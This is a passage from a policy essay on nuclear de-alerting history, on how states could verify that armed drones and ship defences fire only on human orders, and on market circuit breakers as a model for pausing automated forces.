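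Gorbachev replied on 5 October that the Soviet Union would take 503 long-range missiles off alert, keep its heavy bombers off alert, retire six submarines and confine its rail-mounted missiles to their bases. He gave Bush a progress report in Madrid on 29 October. The report, now in the National Security Archive's *Gorbachev's report on the Soviet steps* (1991), gave the number of warheads on the 503 missiles as 1,154.

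The two governments arranged no special inspections. American analysts compared Gorbachev's list with figures that Moscow had already supplied for the START arms-reduction talks, and found that he was giving up less than it seemed. The National Intelligence Council's *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative* (1991) points out that Soviet bombers were already off alert. Most of the missiles were old, and the submarines were due for dismantling. According to the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Analysis of Soviet President Gorbachev's Responses to President Bush's Initiatives* (1991), the Soviets said that 126 of the missiles, a quarter of the total, had already come off alert. The agency also judged that Soviet mobile missiles could launch from their garrisons, so keeping the missile trains there, which satellites could confirm, did not make them less ready to fire.

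START would also have eliminated the American missiles, both the Minuteman IIs and the Poseidons. The bombers were the larger concession, because American crews really had been ready to take off within minutes.

Two states that wanted to try a pause could start the same way, with systems they were about to retire. Each would lose little if the other cheated, but would also learn little about whether the other would give up something it valued. The 1991 arrangement never broke down. The old missiles were later scrapped, and in 1994 the White House still counted the end of the bomber alert among its standing measures.

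### Detargeting, a stand-down in software

In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin promised that by 30 May their long-range missiles would not be aimed at any country. Officials had been discussing targeting since the previous spring, as one of several ways to move on from the Cold War, and no accident or crisis prompted the promise.

The 1994 detargeting pledge changed missiles' target settings but left the warheads on the missiles and the crews on duty. A missile's weapon system stores several possible targets in its computers, and until 1994 American crews routinely left one from the war plan selected. The White House (1994) described detargeting as a change to "weapon-system control settings". Three of the four American missile types would carry no target information. The fourth, the Minuteman III, had an older computer that needed a constant reference to stay aligned, so its crews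 would set it to an area of ocean.

The Pentagon announced on 31 May that it had finished detargeting its missiles, including all 500 Minuteman IIIs, according to FAS's *Mutual Detargeting News*. Russia told Washington that it had taken "comparable" measures, but Washington had only Russia's word for this. The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting* noted that neither country had let outside observers confirm the new settings.

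Three years later Bruce Blair, an analyst who had served in the US Strategic Air Command, told Congress he thought the Russians had put their missiles on a "zero flight plan" but left the wartime targets in each missile's memory (Blair 1997, *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting*). He said the General Staff could re-aim every silo-based missile in ten seconds with a single order over a computer network called Signal-A, and the Americans could re-aim theirs just as fast.

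Blair also concluded that an American missile launched by mistake would come down in the ocean, but a Russian one would switch back to its main wartime target at launch, so the peaceful setting would offer no protection. He based this on his own research, and outsiders could not check either his account or the pledge.

If he was right, detargeting guarded only against a technical accident with an American missile. A rogue crew could have selected a target before firing, and a president who believed a false warning would have ordered the retargeting along with the launch.

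Russia had a false warning on 25 January 1995, eight months after the pledge took effect. Radar crews saw a rocket rising off the coast of Norway and thought it might have come from an American submarine. Aides activated Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, which no Soviet or Russian leader had used in an emergency before. After about eight minutes, senior officers worked out that the rocket was heading far out to sea. It was a scientific probe for studying the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the right people. Russian procedures allowed about 15 minutes between detecting an attack and launching in reply, and re-aiming the missiles would have taken ten seconds of that.

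Officials who defended the pledge said that retargeting at least added a step before a launch could do harm. The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets* (1994) conceded that some observers called the agreement "totally unverifiable" but argued that it would still change how both countries planned. That may be right, since a military that trains every day with no enemy selected could come to think differently about its work. But that benefit depends on better relations lasting, and a pause protocol is meant for times when relations have worsened again.

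The American pledge with China had less substance. Clinton and President Jiang Zemin announced in Beijing on 27 June 1998 that neither country would target strategic nuclear weapons at the other. Ten days later, a reporter at the Pentagon asked about the missing details and was told that American missiles had not been aimed at any country since 1994, so the United States had promised China something it was already doing. The harder subject was American doctrine on the first use of nuclear weapons. A New York Times article kept by FAS (1998) quotes a senior official ruling out any change to that doctrine for China's sake, partly because Japan and other allies relied on it, which left detargeting as the step the two sides could agree on.

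Diamond reports in *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* that Clinton nevertheless claimed the agreement "would completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental launch. This was an overstatement even for American missiles, which could still be launched by accident, even if they then landed in the sea.

The announcements set no end date and no procedure for leaving. A government could have stopped complying in seconds and kept it secret. Outsiders therefore can't say how long either pledge lasted, and it is arguable whether Russia's ever had much effect.

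### The warning centre that never opened

One response to the Norwegian rocket was an agreement between Clinton and Yeltsin in September 1998 to share data on missile launches. In June 2000, Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement to set up a joint centre in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would have worked together to compare what each country's warning systems had detected. The centre would also have stored advance notices of launches. The *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (American Presidency Project, 2000) gives the purpose as preventing a launch caused by a false warning.

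The centre would not have stood any forces down, but it could have helped sustain a pause, which is hard to keep if one side's screens show an attack and it has nobody to ask. Had the centre existed in January 1995, a Russian officer there could have asked an American one what the rocket was.

A temporary version did work. In 1999 the American and Russian governments both worried that computers would misread the year 2000 and report false attacks. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia, United States Reach Agreement on Missile Early Warning Center*, they agreed that September to run a joint centre in Colorado, with American funding and up to 20 Russian officers. They did so even though NATO's air war against Yugoslavia had badly damaged their military ties earlier that year.

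The permanent centre stalled over practical matters and never opened. Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold* cites an American admiral who named cost-sharing and liability among the unresolved issues. Unlike the temporary centre, it had no fixed deadline and no single country paying for it. Distrust might have limited its value even if it had opened. The Jamestown Foundation's *Poland, Norway and Turkey to Share Early Warning Radar Data with Russia*, on a later scheme, quotes a Russian analyst who expected his country's military to be suspicious of any radar data from Poland.

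### The case for physical de-alerting

In 1997 the United States and Russia could together launch more than 5,000 warheads within half an hour. Both planned to fire on warning, before the other side's missiles landed, because they feared losing their own missiles and command posts on the ground. Blair and his colleagues thought a mistaken launch was by then much more likely than a surprise attack. To give leaders more time, they proposed physically changing the weapons so that nobody could launch them in minutes.

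The table sets their main suggestions beside detargeting.

| Step | Time needed to reverse it | How the other side could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the target setting | About ten seconds | No means of checking |
| Pinning open the ignition switches in silos | As long as it takes crews to visit every silo | Inspection |
| Disabling truck-mounted launchers | At least a few hours | Inspection |
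| Keeping submarines at sea on low alert | About a day | No means without elaborate new arrangements |
| Removing warheads from missiles | Weeks | Satellites and inspection |

Russian experts said they had nowhere to store so many warheads. They were considering other measures, such as fixing the heavy silo lids so that only large equipment could open them, removing the battery that runs the guidance system in flight, or replacing each missile's pointed nose with a flat cover. The flat cover would protect the warheads but keep the missile from flying.

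For the longer term, Blair and colleagues suggested electronic seals. A seal on a missile would show whether anyone had put a removed part back, and the other country could read it by satellite over an encrypted link.

A rival can see most of the slow steps in the table, because moving warheads or cranes takes time and leaves traces. Submarines are the exception, because their crews need hours to bring the missiles to full readiness but do this out of sight.

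In *Bruce Blair Memorial Lecture*, von Hippel (2023) recalls that the New York Times and US News and World Report published editorials supporting the article, while the Wall Street Journal published one against it, headlined "Stay on Alert".

### The race to re-alert

Critics worried most about crises. Suppose East can put its warheads back on its missiles in 6 hours and West needs 24. East's crews start work at midnight, only as a precaution. West's satellites spot the cranes at 2 a.m., and West starts too. East is ready at 6 a.m., but West won't be ready until 2 a.m. the next day, so for 20 hours East could attack while West's land-based missiles were useless. Because West's planners know this beforehand, they have a reason to start re-alerting at the first sign of trouble. East then has a reason to start even sooner, through what Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

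The Obama administration accepted a version of this argument. As a candidate, Obama had promised to work with Russia to take missiles off hair-trigger alert. But in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, his administration kept the existing alert posture because lower alert rates could give an adversary "the incentive to attack before 're-alerting' was complete", as quoted in NTI's *Reframing the Nuclear De-Alerting Debate*.

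Supporters of de-alerting reply that nobody has to join the race. An article from the Future of Life Institute argues that the United States would have no good reason to put its land-based missiles back on alert in a crisis, because its submarines can retaliate whatever happens to the silos. In the example, West could watch East's cranes for 20 hours without much fear if it had submarines that East could not find. For this reason, the plan by Blair and colleagues left almost 600 American warheads at sea.

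This answer is good for the United States but was weaker for Russia, which in 1997 typically had only two of its 26 missile submarines on patrol. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch*, argues that cutting each side's alert force to about 500 warheads would not reduce the risk of an accidental launch, because Russia's missiles would remain about as vulnerable to a first strike as before. A government that fears losing its weapons on the ground will want to be able to fire them quickly, whatever it has agreed to.

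Another difficulty, Blair wrote in a chapter of *Reykjavik Revisited*, is that as two countries de-alert further, verification becomes easier but it also matters more that it works. A few hidden missiles change little if each side has hundreds ready, but they could decide a war if neither side has any others ready.

### What this means for automated forces

Two navies facing each other across a strait would have the same choice between physical and software steps. Suppose East has promised West that its armed drones will fire only on a human order. It could do this by changing their software settings, which would take seconds, but West could not see the change. It could also take the weapons off the drones and store them ashore, much as the US Air Force unloaded its bombers in 1991. West could then watch the drones come in and might be allowed to inspect them on the dock, and East would need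 hours to arm them again.

East could not treat the gun on a warship in this way. The crew has less than a minute to respond to an anti-ship missile, so a gun without ammunition is no defence. Blair's plan could tolerate long delays because hundreds of warheads stayed safe at sea while the rest stood down, but a ship has no backup for its last gun. Physical steps therefore suit weapons that a navy can do without for a day, such as drones that patrol near the other side. Close-in defences would probably have to rely on a software setting, which would have all the weaknesses of detargeting.

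Software has one advantage here. If both navies can return to automatic fire within seconds, neither spends 20 hours exposed while the other is ready, so the slow race back to readiness that worried Blair's critics could not happen. The danger would instead come at the moment of switching back, because neither navy would see the other's cranes or crews at work beforehand.

In Blair's account, the Russian missiles returned to their wartime targets by default when something went wrong. A drone could have the same flaw if it goes back to automatic fire whenever it restarts or loses its radio link. A navy that meant to keep its promise would need its engineers to make the drone fall back on the restrained setting instead, and to test that it does.

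## Can a rival check how much a weapon decides for itself?

East can promise that its drones will fire only on a human order, and its engineers can make sure that they do, but West still has to decide whether to believe the promise. The evidence that would convince West, such as the drones' software or a film of their operators at work, could also help West plan an attack.

### How much a rival needs to see

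Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the need for inspections often prevents states from agreeing to limit their weapons. Fear of cheating cannot fully explain why such agreements are so rare, because a state that keeps its word could let its rival inspect. An agreement needs enough monitoring for each side to catch cheating in time to respond, but inspectors who search a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. If they learn too much, their government may gain more by attacking than by keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off.

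Suppose, using invented numbers, that East gains 10 points by secretly leaving its drones in automatic mode and loses 40 if West catches it. East no longer benefits from cheating once the chance of getting caught passes 20%, because 0.2 × 40 equals 0.8 × 10. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 8 points to West, so West would break it for any military advantage worth more than that. Watching from outside gives West only a 5% chance of catching East, which is too low to deter cheating. Reading all the drones' software raises the chance to 90% but gives West an advantage worth 15 points, so West would break the agreement. The two sides can agree only if someone finds a check that has more than a 20% chance of catching East and gives West an advantage worth no more than 8 points, such as one with a 30% chance of detection that reveals secrets worth 3.

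Coe and Vaynman found that governments reasoned this way long before AI. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed international inspections because Britain's stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and its safety depended on keeping this secret. Iraq obstructed inspectors after it had given up its banned weapons because it believed the United States would use the inspectors' findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

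During negotiations for the INF Treaty in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. It later devised a sensor for a factory exit that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. An equivalent for automated weapons would show whether a person had ordered a shot while revealing little else about the weapon.

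But Coe and Vaynman's model fits a missile programme better than it fits switching drones to automatic. They assume that secret arming takes repeated effort, which gives the rival time to notice, and that the rival learns at once if the effort succeeds. East could make that switch in seconds and would have a strong reason to hide it. West would need either constant monitoring or a way to make the switch slower.

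*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how the technology affects the trade-off, using 24 kinds of weapon and weapon platform. It considers how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and they learn more about other things in the process when the technology is widespread.

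Long-range rockets became easier to control when the military and civilian versions became more different. In 1964 a proposed freeze on missiles failed partly because space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets still stood on open pads, so the United States could drop its demand for inspections. Military and civilian satellites became more alike. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

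Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone", the worst combination, where technology is both hard to distinguish and widely used. They place cyber weapons in it, along with drones since 2006. The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. They expect attempts to control military AI to fail for the same reasons. They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead, although a victim could then respond only after the damage was done.

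That forecast extends their theory beyond their evidence. Their 24 cases leave out technologies that only enable or improve other weapons, and they describe AI as one of these. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is more hopeful. It calls a total ban on military AI unworkable but argues that states could prohibit some applications if they defined the bans clearly and could verify compliance.

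The Phalanx doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. It is clearly a military weapon, but West needs to tell its two modes apart. Inspecting a gun that operates on its own would reveal few secrets, but if the gun works with Aegis, an inspector tracing a firing command back to its source might have to examine the whole ship's defences.

### Watching the weapon

The least intrusive check is to watch what a weapon does. East could invite West's officers to a test in which a drone finds a target and waits for an order. The officers would learn that the drone can wait for an order, but they would not know whether it always does.

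Response time is more informative. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) suggests that sensors could pick out weapons that respond much faster than a person can. If East's defences shot down a drone half a second after it appeared, West could be fairly sure that no officer had approved the shot. A slow response would prove much less, because a programmer can add a five-second delay to an automatic system. A test would also show West how quickly East's defences react.

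The number of drones flying together may also be a clue to how much they decide for themselves. Kallenborn doubts that people could individually control hundreds of drones at once, especially if the drones adapt together to what happens around them. But drones that only follow a preloaded route can also fly in large numbers, and few arms controllers worry about that kind of autonomy.

Inspectors could look for the same mismatch at the control stations. If a unit flies 200 armed drones from ten consoles, each operator has 20 to watch. Inspectors could also check whether the operator has to choose a target and then give a separate order to fire, or can press "go" once for a whole group. A well-designed console shows that people can control the drones, but the drones might still be able to fire without it.

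Large test programmes are harder to hide than switching a weapon to automatic mode. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, expect that militarily powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing under autonomous control, which intelligence agencies would have a good chance of noticing. Such evidence would help a rival check a new kind of drone swarm, but not a gun whose automatic mode has been in service since 1980.

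### Blocking the path to the trigger

A physical interlock is a break in the firing circuit that only a person can close, for example by turning a key or holding down a switch. An inspector can trace the wires without reading the software that finds and tracks targets, so an interlock is probably the closest equivalent to the sensor at the factory exit.

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies a similar idea to software. Inspectors would examine only the parts of a drone's code involved in firing, which Mittelsteadt calls "verification zones", and the rest would stay closed in "quarantine zones". Many experts had assumed that inspectors would need to see all the code, since a hidden program anywhere in it might control the weapon. Under Mittelsteadt's proposal, they would instead assume that every closed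 part contained AI and trace where the firing subsystem gets its instructions. If an instruction could come from a closed part, they would have to treat the weapon as one that AI might fire. If all instructions came from a person through parts they had examined, they could accept that a human was in the loop.

He compares this with an iPhone. Apple would presumably be much more willing to let an inspector read the flashlight app's code than the operating system's.

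The Phalanx would fail Mittelsteadt's test even in manual mode, because its computer has to be able to fire the gun when the crew selects automatic. East could pass the test only by fitting an interlock that physically cut the computer's connection to the gun, and the crew would then have to remove it before the gun could defend the ship at full speed. Few captains would accept that delay on a ship that might come under missile attack.

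Drones can tolerate more delay, but the person with the switch is somewhere else. The order reaches the drone by radio and becomes an electrical signal, which the drone's own computer could also produce. East could add a small, separate circuit that releases the weapon only when it receives a code from the control station, one the drone's computer cannot generate. Inspectors would then have to examine that circuit and check that no wire bypassed it.

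A rival could also look for missing parts. Kallenborn points out that a drone with no way to receive remote commands almost certainly operated by itself. He also thinks that the lack of a specialised AI chip would be strong evidence that a weapon was not autonomous. That may hold for a drone that recognises tanks with a camera, but it is a poor rule for air defences, because the Phalanx could fire automatically decades before such chips existed.

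### Listening to the weapon

If a drone receives no radio signal before it fires, it probably acted on its own. If it receives one, an outsider who cannot decrypt the signal won't know whether it was an order to fire, an order to turn left or meaningless traffic sent to make the drone look controlled. Monitoring these signals would also help West locate East's control stations. Orders to a ship's gun travel along a cable inside the hull, where West cannot intercept them.

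West could learn more from intercepted conversations between commanders than from the control link. A government that plans to let its drones fire by themselves has to train crews and write orders, and Kallenborn counts these among the possible sources of evidence. But the agency that intercepts such a conversation may be unwilling to show it to anyone, because that would reveal how it was listening.

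Mittelsteadt proposes monitoring the faint radiation that electronic circuits give off as they run a program. Inspectors could attach a monitor to a system they had already approved, record its normal pattern of radiation and look for changes that might mean someone had altered the software. He says engineers still need to find out whether this and his other methods would work in practice. On a warship, the monitor would also have to work near powerful radars and distinguish a forbidden program from unusual but permitted use.

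### Software fingerprints

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the file or construct a second file that gives the same code.

Inspectors could use a hash as a fingerprint for software. They would examine an approved version of a drone's firing program on East's premises and take away only its hash, not a copy of the program. Months later, they would calculate the hash of the program installed in a drone and compare the two. If the hashes matched, they would know that East had not changed the program.

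A match would not show what the program does. If the inspectors had missed a hidden function the first time, the fingerprint would still match with that function in place. If the crew selects the mode in a separate settings file, much like the "doctrine" on American ships, the program could also have the same fingerprint with the automatic mode on or off. Inspectors would then need to fingerprint the settings as well, and East would have to tell them whenever it changed a setting.

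If the drone's own computer calculates the hash, altered software could report a stored copy of the approved one. Inspectors would instead need to read the drone's memory with equipment that both sides trusted, but East might fear that the equipment could copy or alter the contents. Every bug fix also changes the hash, so inspectors would have to review each new version before they could accept it.

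### Sealed records of each shot

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann concluded that checking software for a hidden autonomous option was "virtually impossible" and that states would find the attempt far too intrusive. They proposed instead collecting evidence that a person had ordered each shot, and opening it only when someone had reason for suspicion. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that campaigns for limits on military robots.

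Their proposal was part of a treaty banning most fully autonomous weapons. It would still allow some automatic defences against missiles and shells, under human supervision, where people are too slow to respond. For a remotely operated weapon, the scheme would work like this:

1. The operator and the responsible commander each have a code that identifies them, perhaps stored in a physical key that the weapon needs in order to work.
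2. The control console records what the operator sees and the commands it receives. A camera films the operator's hands on the controls.
3. When the operator orders a shot, the system saves the stretch of data just before and during the order. East keeps this record.
4. A "glass box" on the console stores a hash of the record and the exact time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann chose the name because, unlike a black box, its hardware and software would be open for anyone to study.
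5. A second glass box on the weapon detects the shot and stores the time, with a hash of the weapon's own data. The console's box also sends it the hash and time of the order, which shows that the two were in contact.
6. Inspectors from an international organisation regularly visit, check the boxes and copy the hashes into a central store. They don't see the records.
7. After a suspicious incident, the organisation can ask East for the record of that shot. It calculates the hash again and compares it with the stored one.

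Suppose West loses a drone at 14:03 on 10 May and suspects that one of East's armed drones fired by itself. East hands over its record, and the hash matches. The console's box recorded the order at 14:03:12 and the weapon's box recorded the shot at 14:03:14, so the order could have caused the shot. If the weapon's box had recorded the shot at 14:03:10, the order would have come too late to cause it. The two boxes' clocks must agree to well under a second, or an honest operator could look guilty.

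A matching hash would prove that East had not altered the record since the box stored the hash, so East could not wait to see what West complained about and then edit the film. This would be an advantage over an ordinary investigation, in which a government can spend weeks preparing its evidence.

But a record can be unaltered and still be false. East could feed the console a fake radar picture, or have the computer choose the target and prompt a sailor to press a button a moment later. The hash would still match because nobody changed the recording afterward. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult, and aim for evidence that is hard to forge. The film could also show a tired operator approving everything the computer suggests, as poorly trained Patriot crews might, and each approval would still count as a human order.

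Missing records are a separate danger. The box on the weapon should reveal a shot that has no matching order at the console, but only if East has registered the weapon and fitted the box. A drone that explodes on its target also destroys its box. East has physical control of both boxes until the inspectors' next visit, so the scheme depends on the boxes being hard to tamper with.

Gubrud and Altmann say a thief who broke into the central store would find only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the hashes, but the store also holds the times. An enemy could use those times to learn how often and on which days East's weapons had fired, which may be useful during a war.

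Opening only part of a record also takes preparation. Inspectors need the complete file to check its hash, so if East wanted to show the film of the operator's hands but hide the radar picture, it would have to hash the two separately from the start.

The scheme records only shots, so it would record nothing during a quiet month in which East had secretly left its defences in automatic mode. The same technique could cover changes of mode if a box stored a hash of the new mode each time the crew moved the switch. After an incident, West could ask to see that day's entries. East could not just hash the word "manual" or "automatic", because anyone holding the hash could try both words and see which matched. It would have to add a long random number to each entry and keep that number secret until it opened the entry.

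Part of the difficulty is trusting whoever runs the central store. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral monitor could avoid the transparency-security trade-off by reporting only whether a state was complying, if both sides trusted it to report cheating and keep secrets. They note that the United States reportedly penetrated the UN's inspection body in Iraq. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme needs less trust because the organisation normally holds only hashes and times, but its staff would see the records themselves after an incident, probably when relations were at their worst.

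### Evidence from wreckage

If East refused to install boxes, West would have to rely on whatever it could collect after a fight. Kallenborn thinks this could become a useful form of verification because armies now lose so many drones. Russia and Ukraine have each built more than a million. A recovered drone may contain flight logs, pictures and video, and investigators can trace its parts and study how its hardware and software work together.

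Military drones are harder to examine than commercial ones. They may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and investigators have no reference copy of their software. Even an intact drone might show only that it could attack by itself. A UN report in March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down" retreating soldiers in Libya. A senior Turkish official denied that anyone had used it that way but acknowledged that Turkish drones could have the technology. To determine whether the drone attacked by itself, investigators would need evidence of what it did on that flight.

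### Why random inspections lose their power

With missiles, inspectors can check a few and draw conclusions about the rest. Suppose East has declared 100 armed drones, all of which are supposed to need a human order, and 10 of them break the rule. Inspectors choose 10 at random. The chance that the first one complies is 90 in 100, the chance that the second does too is 89 in 99, and so on. The chance that they find at least one violation is therefore

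1 − (90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × … × 81/91) = 1 − 0.33 = 0.67, or about 67%.

The result depends on how many drones the inspectors check and how many break the rule.

| Drones inspected out of 100 | Chance of finding a violation if 10 break the rule | Chance if 2 break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 19% |
| 25 | 95% | 44% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 75% |

A 67% chance would deter East in the earlier example, where anything above 20% was enough. Two rogue drones would be much harder to find, but they would be much less useful in a war. Mittelsteadt quotes Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, who said that verification should detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond.

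The calculation assumes that the 10 drones still break the rule when the inspectors reach them. If East reloads approved software while the inspectors are driving from the gate to the hangar, none of the 100 drones will break the rule when inspected. The chance of finding a violation falls from 67% to zero, and stays at zero even if the inspectors check every drone.

Suppose the inspectors manage to arrive without warning and find 100 drones running only permitted software. East could load forbidden software into all of them that evening, and the inspectors' report would be useless by the next morning, though it was accurate when written. A warhead count under New START stayed informative for much longer.

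East could make its software slower to change. If the firing program sat on a chip that crews had to replace by hand, and each replacement took two hours, five crews would need 40 hours to convert 100 drones. Seals on the chips would show inspectors whether anyone had replaced them. Random checks would then regain some of their value. But East would also need 40 hours to repair a dangerous fault in its own software or adapt to a new kind of jamming. And if the approved program already included an automatic mode, a crew could turn it on without replacing anything.

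Sampling also needs a complete list to choose from. If East keeps 20 more drones in an undeclared warehouse, the inspectors will never draw one of them. Drones are much easier to hide than nuclear plants, and inspectors have missed even those. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), early international safeguards focused on declared nuclear facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although all the weapons programmes concerned became known or ended before they produced a weapon.

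In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann propose combining sealed records with routine inspections of the places where states develop, test, make, store and use remotely operated weapons. They expect these measures, along with national intelligence, to make cheating too risky to justify its uncertain military benefits. This seems more likely to deter a large secret programme than a single crew that changes a setting for an hour.

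### What research on checking AI development can offer

Researchers have recently put much more effort into studying how to check agreements on the development of AI models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check how a state is using its most powerful computers. One relies on security features inside AI chips. Two use separate devices, which would either intercept the data passing between chips or measure things such as their power use. The remaining three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

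Baker and colleagues designed these methods for operations that use thousands of AI chips for months. These operations need data centres, which stay in one place and use a lot of power. A drone's computer is small, moves around and may use no more power in automatic mode than in manual. The navy that owns the drone will also object to a foreign device on board much more strongly than a company might object to one in a data centre.

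Secure boot, one of the chip features, could help with the reloading problem. It makes a computer check a program's digital signature at startup and refuse to run anything unapproved. If West had to approve each signature, it could block East from updating its own weapons, which East would never allow. East might accept a chip that ran any program but kept a protected log of what it had run. The log would have to withstand tampering by a government that owned the chip, could take it apart and might have made it. Baker and colleagues expect that states will probably be able to get around the checks based on chips and attached devices until research makes substantial progress.

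Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise conclude that most of the methods they reviewed need years of work. They discuss how to show that the model an evaluator tested is the one its owner uses, a problem that also applies to weapons. One answer is to run the model inside a protected part of a chip that can confirm which code and model are running without revealing them, but they doubt that current chips are secure enough against a determined state.

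Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about physical access, which can often replace the missing technology. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre and put up cameras to make sure nobody removes any. The same cameras in a warship's control room would film the ship's defences at work.

Methods that depend on people need no new inventions. Dozens of sailors may know which mode a ship's weapons are in, and one of them could tell a foreign inspector. Baker and colleagues can't say how well whistleblowing would work, because that depends on how many people are involved in the cheating and how loyal they are. A military crew is likely to be very loyal, and a sailor at sea could not pass on a warning in time to affect a crisis that lasted an hour. Baker and colleagues also note that an agreement can make refusing to cooperate itself a violation. West could then complain if East refused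 to open a sealed record, without guessing what was in it.

Companies may fund some of the research, since they also want to prove claims about their AI systems to customers. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which describes itself as cautiously optimistic about verification, does not expect industry's tools to be as secure as states demand in arms control.

Better tools won't necessarily make the trade-off easier, either. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, improved AI analysis helps inspectors detect violations but also lets them infer more about everything else they see. A film of an operator's hands might seem harmless today, but in a few years software might be able to estimate from it how long East's crews take to respond.

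### What West could rely on

West could already check a good deal about East's drones. Its inspectors could count the declared drones on the dock and check whether they had weapons, a radio receiver and a working interlock. Its radar could measure how close they flew. Hashing is a mature technology, so both navies could, if they agreed, start exchanging daily hashes of their engagement records using ordinary computers. The records might still be false, but neither side could rewrite them undetected after an incident.

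Before either navy could depend on the rest, engineers would need to build a glass box that worked at sea for years in the hands of the government it was meant to check, and then pay skilled people to try to break it. They would also need a trusted way to read a weapon's memory without copying its secrets, and better methods for examining military drones after a crash. None of this seems to require a scientific breakthrough, but someone would have to test it on real weapons.

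Some claims may never be checkable. Nobody is likely to prove that a complex weapon has no hidden way to fire by itself, and West cannot confirm whether a ship's gun is in automatic mode if its inspectors are not allowed on board. West's safest course may be to assume that close-in defences are always in automatic mode and to keep its own aircraft and boats out of range.

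## How would an agreed pause work, step by step?

Even with imperfect checks, East and West could agree that their automated systems will stop reacting to each other for a while when something goes wrong. Financial exchanges already use similar pauses for trading software, which can also react to other software faster than people can follow.

### Five seconds in a futures market

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share and futures prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Part of the fall took place in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Many traders had left stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010) describes how these orders triggered one another. One order to sell 150 contracts pushed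 the price from 1062 points to 1058.25, which triggered another order that pushed it to 1056.

At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's computers stopped matching buyers with sellers for five seconds. CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the two American market regulators, explains that this "stop logic" starts a pause if the waiting stop-loss orders would set off a cascade that moved the E-mini's price by more than six points. During the halt, traders could still enter most kinds of order and change or cancel old ones, so buyers had time to come forward. Trading resumed at 1056.75, and within three minutes the price reached 1097.

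The halt came before the recovery, but it may not have caused all of it. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, and Duffy, then its chairman, both credit the pause. Yet by Duffy's own account, several firms were buying again at a price of 1056, apparently just before the halt began. The regulators' final report, as quoted by Mother Jones (2010), is more cautious, finding only that selling pressure partly eased and buying interest grew during the pause, and that prices then stabilised. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the fund behind the largest sale kept selling until 2:51, so the price recovered while one of the original causes was still present.

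The halt covered only the E-mini, and Duffy reports that individual shares went on falling for minutes. The market-wide halts that exchanges had introduced after the 1987 crash did not apply, because at that time of day they required a 20% fall and the Dow Jones index had dropped by just under 10%. The SEC approved new rules in May 2012, according to its *Investor Bulletin*. Under the current rules, set out in *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% from the previous day's close, unless this happens after 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall closes the market for the rest of the day. Trading in a single share pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption* (2020) reports four market-wide halts at the 7% level by 23 March of that year, as the pandemic spread.

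### Where a strait differs from an exchange

One company's computers matched every E-mini trade, so the company could stop all of them at once. Two navies have no shared system like that. Share trading didn't have one in 2010 either, because several exchanges dealt in the same shares. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in falling shares to let buyers catch up, orders went to other exchanges. The CFTC and SEC report that some people thought this made prices fall further, while others thought the slowdown had brought in buyers. If East stopped its drones but left its coastal missile batteries in automatic mode, the fighting could similarly shift to the batteries.

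An exchange can also see every waiting order, so its computers can work out what is about to happen. East can list only the shots its own systems are about to fire, not West's.

A ship's captain also has much more to fear than a trader does from stopping at the wrong moment. Traders aren't trying to destroy each other, so a halt may cost them money but doesn't put their lives at risk. Some of their losses can also be reversed. After the 2010 crash, the exchanges cancelled trades made at 60% or more below the earlier price, but the sinking of a ship can't be undone.

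### Proposals for battlefield circuit breakers

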